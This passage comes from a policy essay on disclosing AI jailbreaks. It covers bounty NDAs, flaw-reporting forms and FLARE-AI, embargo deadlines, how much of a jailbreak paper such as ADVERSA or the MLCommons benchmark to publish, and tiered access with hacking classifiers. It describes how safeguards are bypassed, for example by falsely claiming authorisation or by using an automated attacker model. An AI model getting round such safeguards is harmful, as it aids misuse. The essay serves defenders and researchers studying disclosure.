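The main reason for NDAs, which Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept, is to stop finders from publishing a jailbreak before the company has fixed it. Confidentiality also matters because a biological bounty gives participants a list of dangerous questions, and a successful answer may itself be hazardous. If the questions leaked, people could tailor attacks to them, and the company would need a new test. A jailbreak that a company counts as resolved may still work in a modified form. Without NDAs, companies might also tell outsiders less about their safeguards.

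These reasons justify keeping prompts, answers and test questions secret, but they do much less to justify a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that covers everything and never ends. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would accept an NDA to point out an organisation's faults, perhaps for no money. Under such an agreement, participants can't ask the public or another expert to judge a submission the company has rejected. Policymakers also can't see how many jailbreaks people have found or how long the fixes took.

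Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower agreement. Harmful answers and full prompts would stay confidential, but finders could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period. They could also tell governments and any other company whose models have the same flaw. This would keep nearly all the protection that NDAs provide. The main risk is that even a general description might help someone revive a jailbreak that the company had only partly blocked, so a finder might also have to leave out the class of attack.

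Anthropic's cyber channel is good evidence that a developer can accept reports about dangerous jailbreaks without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic treats the two subjects differently because it came under more outside pressure over hacking, after the government's action against Fable 5. The difference in subject could also matter, because if a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, someone can patch the software, whereas instructions for a weapon stay dangerous once they are public. That is a reason to keep the instructions secret, but it hardly explains why a participant should need permission to warn OpenAI that its model has the same weakness.

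Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers its websites and other internet-facing systems, asks anyone who finds a vulnerability affecting several AI services to report it to each company separately. Extending that rule to the biological bounty would pose little risk to Anthropic, because the other companies would also have strong reasons to keep the details private.

### Reproducing the flaw

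A company that receives the researcher's report will try to reproduce the failure. Brown and Jaycox write that Google's staff sometimes can't, even with a well-written report and a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently to the same request, later training can make a flaw disappear and come back, and one model may answer the same prompt differently each time. After a failed attempt, staff don't know whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the attack works only about once in a hundred tries. If it does, they would need about 300 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it work at least once.

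OpenAI limits this work with a minimum success rate. Its public bounty for safety problems, launched in March (OpenAI, 2026), excludes jailbreaks but accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's AI agent at least half the time. Staff can check such a report in a few attempts, since an attack that works half the time has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five. But the rule also excludes attacks that could do a lot of damage. If an attacker hid a prompt injection on a web page and it hijacked one agent in ten, it would hijack about 100 of the first 1,000 agents to read the page.

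A better report would help more than a minimum rate. In March 2025 Longpre and 33 co-authors published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and Appel describe the form in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. It has fields for the system, the time, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the policy it violates, and for a flaw in a model's answers, a recommended measure of how often the bad answer appears. Staff who read that an attack works one time in 20 will know that ten failures in a row are only weak evidence against the report, because that would happen about 60 per cent of the time.

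Existing forms often don't collect information that developers need. Longpre and colleagues found that most collect only the model's name, although developers also want to know the version, the finder's location, and whether the finder used the website, a programming interface (API) or another company's product. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms included a question about whether the finder had already published the flaw or was about to, which recipients said was critical in deciding which reports to handle first. Forms can also be too long. The one for MITRE ATLAS had 53 fields, compared with seven on OpenAI's security bounty form.

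The researcher has to decide how much of the weapon instructions to include as evidence. Barton-Cooper blacked out parts of the screenshots sent to xAI, which reduced the danger if someone intercepted them but left the company with less to verify. A researcher can avoid part of this problem by sending the technique and letting the company's staff generate the answers. Even possessing the evidence can be illegal if it is child sexual abuse material, and Longpre and colleagues found that few reporting systems give guidance about it.

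### Telling the other companies

The researcher's jailbreak works on three companies' models, but reporting it to one will probably not alert the other two. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports they receive with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. The researcher therefore has to contact each company. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026) that filling in the forms for a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

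It can also be hard to tell which companies to contact, because many sellers don't disclose that their product runs on another company's model. Piao and colleagues recommend that these sellers either forward relevant reports to the model's developer or name the developer and link to its policy.

A coordinator can take over this work, but companies may not all get the same notice. When CERT/CC handled the two jailbreaks that worked on several companies' chatbots in 2025, it gave most companies 50 days to prepare before it published, but Meta had 38 and X had 17. There may have been good reasons for the difference, such as difficulty finding the right contact. But if an embargo starts when the first company hears of a flaw, the last company to hear has much less time, and restarting the embargo for each new company could delay publication indefinitely.

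Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argued in *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024) that AI needs a disclosure process that covers more than security vulnerabilities. The 2025 paper by Longpre and co-authors was more detailed. Besides the standard report, it proposed that every developer set up a disclosure programme with a broad scope and clear rules for testers. Finders could submit reports anonymously and stay in touch with the company while it reproduced and fixed the flaw, which an email address alone does not allow. The company would also promise not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules.

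The paper's most ambitious proposal was a Disclosure Coordination Center. As Longpre and Appel describe it, the centre would receive flaw reports and pass them to everyone who could help, including data suppliers, developers, websites that host models, app makers and government agencies. It would set an embargo for sensitive flaws, handle extension requests and eventually inform the public. This would save finders a lot of work, but a centre with no legal powers could not make a company answer or fix anything. Its main leverage would be the threat of publication, which is weaker when the details are too dangerous to publish.

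### What FLARE-AI does

In July 2026 a group from several universities and other organisations released FLARE-AI, an open-source website for reporting AI flaws. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts at 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and CERT/CC. The form begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the last answer is yes, the site directs the finder to the proper authorities and does not accept the material. Otherwise, the first two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, though a finder can fill in up to 30.

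The site then turns the answers into a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Based on the models named in the report, it suggests recipients such as the developers, security agencies, coordinators and public databases of AI failures. The finder chooses which of them get the report, or just downloads a copy. One possible recipient is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, a recipient can fix the flaw itself or coordinate a fix among the affected companies, much as CERT/CC does for software flaws.

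Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that FLARE-AI sends reports directly into CERT/CC's process, but the system was only partly working when it launched. Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said it delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them. For the others, it produced a list of recipients and a file the finder could send. This still saves the finder from writing three different reports. There is no evidence yet on whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes, and Longpre and colleagues list both as questions for future research.

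Making it easy to send a report to many recipients also raises the risk of a leak. Longpre and colleagues warn that a central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers, so FLARE-AI does not keep the reports. But the recipients do, and a single submission could put a working jailbreak in a dozen inboxes. The site preselects likely recipients, including databases, some of which publish what they receive. The researcher with the biological jailbreak would need to remove those databases from the list until the embargo ended.

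Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a clearinghouse that would check the identity of finders and grade each jailbreak against one standard. It would notify all affected companies and the relevant government bodies at the same time, which would avoid the unequal notice periods in CERT/CC's case. Developers would fund the rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish statistics on how many jailbreaks people found in each model and how long the fixes took. The statistics might be the most valuable part, since outsiders now have almost no way to compare how companies respond. But developers would have to agree to join, and those slowest to fix jailbreaks would have the least reason to do so.

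### Deciding when the flaw is fixed

An embargo on an ordinary software flaw usually ends soon after the vendor releases a patch. It is less clear when an embargo on a jailbreak should end, because the fix may be only partial. The company and the finder could agree in advance on a test of the fix, such as a maximum success rate over several hundred attempts with both the original prompt and new variations. Without an agreed test, the company could announce a fix prematurely to reassure its customers, or delay the announcement indefinitely to prevent publication.

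People who report a flaw can test the company's fix better if they hold back some of their attacks. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which the non-profit AI evaluator adopted in August 2026, promises developers representative examples of a flaw but reserves the right to withhold some of the attacks. Transluce can then use those to check whether the developer has fixed the general problem or just the examples. Withholding attacks leaves the developer with less material for building a fix, so an evaluator would do best to share most of them and keep only enough for a reliable test.

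Anthropic acknowledges that a jailbreak may exploit a fundamental capability of a model and take a long time to block. In that case, the finder and the company should probably agree on a date for precautions, such as restricting who can use the affected function, because an embargo that lasts until a complete fix might never end.

### How long an embargo should last

AI is making the usual 90-day embargo on software flaws look too long. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (November 2026) announced a limit of 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for all others. The limits apply to flaws that Anthropic finds in other people's software, largely with its own models, and reports from 1 January 2027. They do not cover flaws that outsiders find in Claude.

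Anthropic argues that the old limit rested on two outdated assumptions. The first was that people write fixes at human speed, but models can now help. The second was that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, though its announcement gives no figures.

RAND's older estimate was that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of flaws within a year. At that rate, the chance of someone else finding a flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4 per cent, which is why 90 days used to seem safe. If the rate rose to 1 per cent a day, the chance would be 59 per cent over 90 days and 26 per cent over 30.

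A shorter deadline protects people only if the vendor meets it. Suppose again that an unfixed flaw causes one unit of harm for each day that attackers know about it, and that they learn of it either by discovering it themselves or by reading what the finder publishes at the deadline. With a 90-day deadline, the vendor fixes the flaw on day 60. The table compares the expected harm under the 90-day deadline with the expected harm under a 30-day deadline.

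| Rediscovery rate per day | 90-day deadline, fixed on day 60 | 30-day deadline, fixed on day 30 | 30-day deadline, still not fixed until day 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9 | 4.1 | 34.1 |
| 10% | 50.0 | 20.5 | 50.5 |

At the lower rate, the short deadline cuts the harm by almost three quarters if the vendor hurries, but more than doubles it if the vendor doesn't. At the higher rate, the short deadline adds little harm even if the vendor is slow, because attackers would probably have found the flaw by day 30 anyway. This supports Anthropic's argument if rediscovery really has become that fast. It also suggests that finders should set shorter deadlines for flaws that any capable model could find, and longer ones for flaws that took unusual skill to find.

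Anthropic has made some allowances for slow vendors. It will agree to a longer schedule for software that is hard to update, such as the systems that run critical infrastructure, and it tries to include a patch or a temporary remedy with each report. It will also agree on a manageable pace with volunteers who maintain free software before sending them many reports at once. If a vendor doesn't reply, Anthropic will aim to contact an outside coordinator after 15 days, down from 30. The limit for flaws that attackers are already using remains seven days. Anthropic didn't always enforce the old deadline. Some serious flaws had passed 90 days without Anthropic publishing them, and their maintainers are getting another 30 days.

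OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025), which also concerns flaws in other people's software, doesn't commit OpenAI to a fixed timetable. OpenAI usually publishes only with the vendor's consent, but it may publish without it if the vendor doesn't respond or attackers are already exploiting the flaw. This flexibility helps a vendor with a difficult repair, but it puts less pressure on a slow vendor, which can't be sure when or whether OpenAI will publish.

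Thirty days seems a reasonable starting point for a jailbreak of a model that runs on its developer's own servers, since the developer can update the model for everyone at once and other people may soon find the same jailbreak. Anthropic had a new classifier ready for Fable 5 within three weeks of Amazon's report, though it was under extraordinary pressure and the technique was narrow. A universal jailbreak could take longer to fix, especially if several companies have to respond, so the finder could give a short extension to any company that shows real progress.

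Anthropic's biological bounty has no such deadline. The company is willing to publish another firm's serious software flaw after 30 days, but participants in its bounty can't publish a jailbreak without its consent. The difference is partly reasonable, because a complete software patch protects anyone who installs it, while a jailbreak may still work after a fix. But the same concern applies to Anthropic's cyber channel, where the company has agreed to let finders publish.

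### When to publish

Transluce's policy is one of the clearest attempts to set a disclosure deadline specifically for AI flaws. Transluce divides these into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a flaw must be reproducible, widely agreed to be undesirable, likely to give malicious people meaningful help in the near term, and fixable with a specific technical change. These include universal jailbreaks and the most serious weaknesses in safeguards against hacking and biological misuse. Transluce generally reports security vulnerabilities to the developer first and publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to wait longer and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the problem. It may also warn other developers whose systems could be affected.

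Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing a report of a behavioural flaw, such as a model flattering users, deceiving them or handling a mental health crisis badly. It considers whether the developer could fix the flaw in time and whether secrecy would protect anyone. This approach seems right, because criminals gain little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, but customers can use the information to choose a safer product.

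The researcher's biological jailbreak is harder to classify. Transluce lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but a jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix would not meet its definition of one. Transluce could still keep the details private under an exception for information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, which it considers especially relevant to open-weight models. In that case, the public might learn that the jailbreak exists and which models it affects, but not how to use it.

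Transluce makes other exceptions. It may remove personal information, and it may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or have no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour. This gives developers a reason to treat researchers well, but their users could be harmed if Transluce publishes a flaw before anyone has fixed it. Transluce may also sign NDAs in return for privileged access to a developer's systems. It says it will try to follow the spirit of its policy in those cases, but an NDA could prevent it from publishing after 60 days.

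## Publishing research with parts held back

Researchers who keep the details of an attack private still have to persuade readers that it works. The usual way is to let others rerun the attack, which requires the same details a criminal would want. Authors therefore publish some parts of their work and withhold others. How much this protects anyone depends on which parts they withhold and what a reader can rebuild from the rest.

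### What authors can withhold

Withholding the exact prompts stops attackers from pasting them straight into a chatbot, but it protects little if the paper describes the technique in detail. It also means nobody else can confirm that the prompts worked or try them on a later model to see whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

Withholding code matters more when an attack takes many attempts, because a program that writes, sends and scores prompts does that work for whoever runs it. But without the code, other researchers have to build their own version, and if theirs fails, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or they made a mistake.

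Authors can also withhold their data, such as the list of forbidden requests they used. This keeps people from getting ideas for misuse from the list, and keeps developers from training a model to refuse those requests and little else. But readers then can't judge whether the requests were dangerous.

The harmful answers are often the most dangerous part, since someone who has the answer no longer needs the jailbreak. They are also the evidence that the jailbreak succeeded. In many studies an AI model grades the answers, and it can be wrong. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) found in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that their AI judges tended to label safe answers as unsafe. Readers who see only the success rate cannot detect such errors.

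Some authors don't say which system did worst. This keeps attackers from learning which one to target, but that information isn't very useful when they can try each chatbot themselves, as the Boko Haram members did. Customers lose more, because they can't avoid the weakest product, and its maker escapes the embarrassment that might have prompted a fix.

### Ways of withholding it

The simplest method is redaction, in which the author deletes the sensitive parts and publishes the rest. An author can also report how much each part of a technique contributes and identify the parts only by number. Developers then learn that combinations are a problem without being shown how to carry out the attack.

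Redaction fails when the published parts can replace the missing ones. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an AI model trained to attack other models over conversations of up to ten rounds. In 15 conversations with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, it produced four jailbreaks. Owiredu-Ashley withheld the attack prompts and the descriptions of two of the five harmful objectives, but released the code and the attacker model. Anyone with the hardware to run that model can use it to write new prompts, so withholding the old ones does very little to hinder a capable attacker, though it still stops people who would only have copied and pasted them.

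The paper is also unclear about what else is public. It lists conversation logs among the released material, but its ethics section says the generated content "was not distributed". Authors who redact their work should state exactly what they removed, so that others can judge both the danger and the evidence.

Researchers can withhold the details of an attack until there is a fix, as under a vendor's embargo. Other researchers have to wait to replicate the work, but they eventually get all the details. Delay suits flaws in models that run on a developer's own servers better than flaws in open-weight models.

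With release on request, the author withholds the material from publication but gives it to people who ask for it and seem trustworthy. Those people can then replicate the work. This keeps out casual attackers, but an impostor may get through, and every approved copy can leak. Owiredu-Ashley offers the full material to researchers who want to replicate the work, and summaries of the withheld objectives to "verified AI safety researchers". The paper does not explain how researchers become verified.

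The most restrictive method is to publish only summary results, such as a success rate for each kind of attack. An attacker learns roughly which kinds of attack work but gets nothing to run. Readers have to trust the author on almost everything, unless someone independent has inspected the withheld material.

### What authors of hacking papers publish

The best count of what authors release comes from *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026), which audited 54 papers that introduce AI agents for breaking into computer systems. Those papers belong to a neighbouring field, attacks made with AI rather than on it, so the audit doesn't show how often jailbreak researchers withhold material. But researchers in both fields face much the same dilemma over releasing a working tool.

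| What the paper reported | Papers | What the count includes |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of dual-use risk | 31 | 19 with a concrete example or impact, 12 with only a mention |
| Release of source code or prompts | 27 | 21 that published code, 6 that printed attack prompts without the full code |
| No release | 27 | 4 that withheld or restricted access for security reasons, 23 that did not mention availability |
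| A specific countermeasure | 8 | 4 that withheld or restricted access, 4 with defensive advice specific to language models |

Happe and Cito summarise this as about four papers recognising the danger for every one that does something about it. The gap is real, but its size depends on how they sorted the papers. Eight papers took a specific countermeasure, but only seven of them were among the 31 that recognised the risk. The other withheld material for security reasons but, on their coding, did not discuss dual use at all. If general advice to defenders also counts, such as keeping systems well secured, the number rises from eight to 17 and the gap falls to about two to one.

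Most of the 27 papers in the "no release" group never mentioned whether the tool was available, so the table doesn't show that half the authors chose secrecy. Some may have been cautious, and others may not have got round to tidying their code. The four papers that gave security as a reason are the only clear cases of deliberate withholding.

Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to recognise dual-use risk (19 of 27) than papers that did not (12 of 27). With so few papers, the difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that authors who recognise the risk tend to withhold their tools. Perhaps authors who release a tool feel they have to justify doing so.

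In nine of the audited papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards to make it hack. None of these papers reported telling the model's developer about the bypass. Three papers reported contacting a developer about dangerous abilities the researchers had observed. Happe and Cito think researchers treat a bypass as a by-product that isn't worth reporting. This seems the easiest failure to correct, because researchers can tell the developer privately without cutting anything from the paper.

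The audit records only what papers report, so it would miss a private warning that an author never mentioned. Happe did the main coding, two AI models coded the papers again as a check, and both authors settled the disagreements. They had also written five of the 54 papers, which could have made them lenient, although they published their verdict on every paper.

### The MLCommons release rules

MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains AI benchmarks, published rules for releasing jailbreak research with its October 2026 benchmark. The benchmark tests eight open-weight models with 264 harmful requests, first unaltered and then modified with known jailbreak techniques. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08 to 18.65 per cent when the requests were modified.

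Maple and colleagues base release decisions mainly on four properties of a weakness:

- severity, or how bad the resulting harm could be
- transferability, or whether the attack works on other models
- scalability, or how easily someone can use it many times
- patchability, or whether anyone can fix it

They also consider any other consequences publication might have, and whether the information merely documents a weakness or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. This last test matters because the four properties describe the flaw, while an author has to decide whether to publish a particular prompt, program or table of results.

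Two hypothetical findings illustrate how the rules work.

| Property | Finding A | Finding B |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Could contribute to many deaths | Produces offensive text |
| Transferability | Affects several companies' models, some of them open-weight | Affects one model |
| Scalability | Anyone can repeat it at almost no cost | Takes an hour of fresh work for each request |
| Patchability | Nobody can fix the downloaded copies | The developer has fixed it on its own servers |

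For Finding A, all four properties favour withholding. The author could publish the fact that the weakness exists, its broad category and results pooled across models. The developers and a few auditors would get the technique, and the harmful answers would stay private. For Finding B, once someone had checked the fix, the author could publish almost everything, including the prompts, which other researchers could try on later models.

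The rules are less helpful when the properties conflict. If Finding A affected only one company's hosted model and the company had fixed it, the fix would favour publication, but the finding's severity would still favour secrecy. Maple and colleagues give no weights or thresholds, so two careful authors could reach opposite decisions. Patchability can also mislead. Nobody can patch the downloaded copies of an open-weight model, which favours secrecy, but withholding a jailbreak does little to stop people who can retrain the model.

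### How MLCommons applied its rules

Maple and colleagues treated each decision to publish as irreversible and judged material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. They asked whether the content has a lawful use, how capable the likely attackers are, and whether attackers mainly lack information or physical materials. They closely scrutinised information about weapons of mass destruction because specialised knowledge is one of the main barriers to making them.

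This cautious standard is reasonable for weapons, but applied everywhere, it would lead authors to withhold too much. The worst result of publishing is usually vivid, while the harm from secrecy is spread out and easy to overlook, as when a hospital unknowingly chooses a weak model. An author should estimate the worst realistic result of publishing and of withholding.

MLCommons names the systems it tested for the benchmark and publishes an overall grade for each. It withholds the specific attacks, the altered prompts, the code and some workings of its AI judges. It also withholds each system's results for individual kinds of harm, mainly because they may be inaccurate. Each kind of harm had only 24 original requests, and the judges made more errors than MLCommons considers acceptable. If a system answered three of the 24 unaltered requests unsafely, the observed rate would be 12.5 per cent,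 but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3 to 32 per cent. If these results were published, a company could lose customers because of a difference that was only noise.

MLCommons expects to publish more of these results when it can attach margins of error, except for weapons of mass destruction, where it expects never to publish anything more detailed than results pooled across all the systems. Child sexual exploitation content has no lawful purpose, but MLCommons plans to publish each system's test results in that category because child-safety experts advised that organisations responding to such abuse could use them.

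Secrecy also keeps the test useful. If the prompts were public, a developer could train its model to refuse them and score better without making the model much safer. The benchmark JBDistill instead generates new prompts for each round. Researchers can then publish old prompts without revealing the next test, although criminals can still use the published ones.

Readers can't check the withheld material, so MLCommons keeps complete records for authorised auditors and trusted researchers. So far, one of its member organisations has reviewed how MLCommons implemented the attacks, but a member is not fully independent of the consortium. An outside auditor could rerun a random sample of the attacks and publish how often its results matched those of MLCommons, without revealing anything useful to attackers.

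### What conferences require

Conferences can influence what authors withhold because authors would much rather write an awkward paragraph on ethics than have their paper rejected. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. In this table, "conditional" covers both requirements that apply only to some papers and practices that the conference only encourages.

| Requirement | USENIX Security | IEEE S&P | EuroS&P | CCS | NDSS | AsiaCCS |
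|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Titled ethics section | Required | Required | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Analysis of benefits and harms | Required | Conditional | Required | Conditional | Required | No |
| Mitigations | Required | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |
| Discussion of misuse | Conditional | No | No | Conditional | No | No |
| Coordinated disclosure of flaws | Conditional | Conditional | No | Conditional | Conditional | No |

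All six conferences may reject a paper for neglecting ethics, but EuroS&P and AsiaCCS explain what they want in only a sentence or two. An author who resubmits a paper to another conference may therefore have to write an ethics analysis that the first did not ask for.

USENIX Security has the strictest rules. Authors must identify who could gain or suffer from the work, weigh the harms and explain why they went ahead. They must also describe their mitigations or list the risks they left unmitigated. An author could release a complete attack tool and still satisfy that last rule by listing criminal use as an unmitigated risk.

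Most of the 54 hacking papers would not meet the new rules, since only 20 had a titled ethics section. But Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will change much, because authors can meet most of them by writing about harm without preventing any. They cite an earlier audit of impact statements written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as a sign that a norm alone does not make researchers deal with harm. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and advice for defenders. They also recommend that authors report any bypass of a model's safeguards to its developer.

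The demand for mitigations can conflict with the demand for replication. JailbreakBench, a widely used research benchmark, requires those who submit an attack to publish it so that others can reproduce the result. This lets even a student with no contacts in the field check a well-known result, but an author who withholds prompts to reduce misuse can't meet the requirement. Maple and colleagues took the opposite position for their own benchmark. Keeping attacks private prevents a test from becoming outdated.

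A conference could reduce the conflict by accepting confidential appendices. Reviewers would see the prompts and a sample of the answers, and the published paper would state what the reviewers had checked. This would give reviewers more work, and each extra reader could leak the material. For a dangerous attack, one or two specialist reviewers would probably be enough.

### Claims that outsiders can't check

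Jailbreakers who post their findings online have no reviewers to show the details to. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. According to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*, the claimed bypass produced harmful material about hacking and chemistry, and Pliny later published the model's supposed hidden instructions. Anthropic replied that the posted examples did not prove a real jailbreak, and did not confirm that the instructions were genuine.

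Examples alone could hardly settle the matter. SecurityWeek noted that Fable 5 passes requests in sensitive areas to the weaker Opus 4.8, so an alarming answer might have come from that model, with the safeguards working as Anthropic intended. Outsiders would need to know which model answered and whether the answer was any use to an attacker.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether someone who announces a universal jailbreak but withholds the method is being responsible or bluffing. The finder could demonstrate the method privately to a government institute or an independent tester, which would then confirm only that it worked, on which model and for how many kinds of request. Maple and colleagues also suggest timestamped submissions, which let researchers prove later that they had a finding first. That would remove one reason to publish early, although a timestamp does not show that the attack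 works.

### Whether withholding is worth the cost

Attackers may discover the withheld details for themselves. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty programme, wrote that it already had 11 working jailbreaks when one made headlines in June. Its business is collecting jailbreaks, so it has reason to stress how many there are, but its claim fits the other evidence that they are common. The claim shows that attackers may have alternatives to a withheld technique, but not that they would have found any particular technique themselves. Withholding therefore makes most sense for techniques that others would be slow to rediscover.

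Release on request also favours the well-connected. A professor at a famous university can expect an answer from the author, while an independent researcher, or one in a country the author knows little about, may get none. Because authors are free to refuse critics, those left out may include the people most likely to challenge the result. Authors could make this fairer by publishing their criteria, promising an answer within a set time and letting someone else decide on requests. A university or a benchmark organisation could handle requests for many papers, and continue to do so after an author changed jobs.

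The best argument for withholding a working artefact is that having it saves labour even when the idea behind it is public. In early tests for *ADVERSA*, Owiredu-Ashley found that GPT-4 refused about 85 per cent of requests to write attacks, so the project needed a specially trained attacker model, which took more than 10,000 training examples to build. Someone who downloads the finished model avoids the work that a reader of only the paper's summary would still have to do. The saving is limited, because the attacker model sometimes refused to attack and, in longer trial runs, drifted from its objective and began complimenting its target.

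This argument favours withholding tools before ideas. *ADVERSA* did roughly the reverse, releasing its attacker model but withholding some of the prompts the model had written. Other researchers have a legitimate need for an attacker model to repeat the experiment, but the paper's author could have released it on request, along with the prompts.

Authors should normally share whatever they withhold from the public with the companies that can fix the flaw. Owiredu-Ashley notified none of the three developers, reasoning that the general techniques were already well known. That is a fair reason not to treat the finding as a new vulnerability, but the exact prompts had just worked on the companies' models, and their safety teams could have used them as tests.

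## Restricting who may use attack tools and capable models

An author who withholds a tool from publication can still share it with people who ask, but every copy can leak. The developer of an AI model can avoid handing out copies by keeping the model on its own servers and letting people use it there. Toby Shevlane calls this approach structured access. *Structured access* (2022) describes "controlled, arm's length interactions" that keep dangerous capabilities from spreading while people continue to use the safe ones.

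Shevlane distinguishes between using an AI system and possessing the information it consists of. Someone who downloads a model can do both, and can therefore copy it, study it and remove its safeguards. A customer who sends requests to a hosted model can only use it, so the developer can limit who uses it and for what, stop users from modifying it to escape those limits, and end their access later. The main objection is that this control gives a few companies great power over who benefits from the technology.

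### What structured access can protect

The owner of a collection of jailbreaks can control it only by not handing out copies. A chatbot company that wants to test its model against the collection could ask the owner to run the attacks and report the results. The prompts would still appear in the company's logs. That is fine if the company uses them to repair its model, but a private test set becomes less private each time someone runs it against a hosted model. Access to an automated attacker like OpenAI's GPT-Red would be easier to restrict, because its owner could host it and let customers use it only against systems they control.

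Evaluators need access that ordinary customers should not have, such as access to a version of a model that refuses less. In June 2026 Anthropic promised designated US government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with technical staff to work alongside the testers. A developer can closely supervise a few evaluators. The main danger is probably that someone steals their credentials or findings.

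The largest access programmes cover models that can produce attacks, mostly on ordinary software. People outside a programme can try to get the same capabilities by jailbreaking the public version of the model.

### An access decision, step by step

Consider a five-person security firm that has a hospital's permission to attack its network and wants a capable model to help.

A firm that wants access has to prove its identity. OpenAI launched its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, and individuals could verify themselves through an automated check, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. For a business, an administrator has to approve and submit the application. An identity check makes it harder for someone expelled from the programme to return under another name, but it can't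 reveal what a person intends.

Account security matters as much as the initial check, because someone who takes over an approved account doesn't need a jailbreak. OpenAI required individual members to use hardware security keys from September (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). Members of Anthropic's entry tier have until 15 December to adopt a phishing-resistant login method and stop using API keys, according to a Korean summary of the rules, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026).

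The firm also has to explain its purpose, and OpenAI may ask about its security expertise and the work it wants to do. OpenAI also considers the firm's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem". This criterion is sensible when places are limited, but it favours a vendor with millions of users over a five-person team protecting one hospital.

Authorisation is harder to check, because it has to come from the owner of the system being tested, such as a hospital. OpenAI allows members of its access programme to test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and relies partly on legal attestations. Cisco's Talos group studied hackers' logs and found that the hackers often got past refusals just by claiming to have permission. A member of an access programme could make the same false claim, but the company would know who made it.

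Approval covers only certain tasks and models. At OpenAI, the reduced refusals are off by default, and an administrator has to enable them for particular people or projects. The firm could use them for its own work on the hospital's network but couldn't share the access with the hospital. Some safeguards remain even for approved users.

The company then keeps records of what the firm does. Anthropic requires members to accept data retention, and LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes specialists as accepting closer monitoring in return for fewer filters. Logs help a company notice a stolen account or a member who goes beyond the agreed work. They also contain details of the hospital's unfixed flaws, so a break-in at the AI company could expose those flaws.

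If a firm breaks the rules, the company that provides the tool or model can revoke its access. This stops new requests, but the firm keeps any exploit it has already saved. Withdrawing access can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, as happened to Anthropic's customers in June when a government order took both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

### One model, two sets of safeguards

Those two products are a clear example of structured access. Anthropic gave Project Glasswing's vetted partners the underlying model with fewer safeguards, and gave everyone else the same model with the strictest safeguards it had ever used. In the month before launch, the company doubled the number of staff working on them.

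In July Anthropic explained how Fable 5's classifiers were meant to sort requests about hacking.

| Category | Examples | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other public models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known legitimate users |
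| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign | Secure coding, applying patches, analysing logs or captured malware | Allow |

Besides crimes, the prohibited category includes some techniques that Anthropic concedes defenders regularly practise, such as avoiding detection. It blocks them because they help attackers far more. Professionals make high-risk requests, by contrast, every day, and only the context shows whether a particular request is legitimate. A classifier applied to one conversation has little of that context, which is the best argument for checking users as well as requests.

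The boundary between high and low risk depends partly on what other models can do. Anthropic would want to block a search for a flaw that only Fable 5 could find, but once rival models can find it too, Anthropic would rather let defenders use Fable 5 to find and fix it. This follows the same logic as the zero-gain rule in Anthropic's severity scale, but it is harder to apply in advance because nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. The classifier has to estimate that difficulty from the request.

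### How the safety margin works

Fable 5 has a safety margin because a classifier that blocked only clearly dangerous requests would miss the ambiguous ones. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a model receives 10,000 requests about security, 100 from attackers and 9,900 from defenders. A classifier gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and the company blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses.

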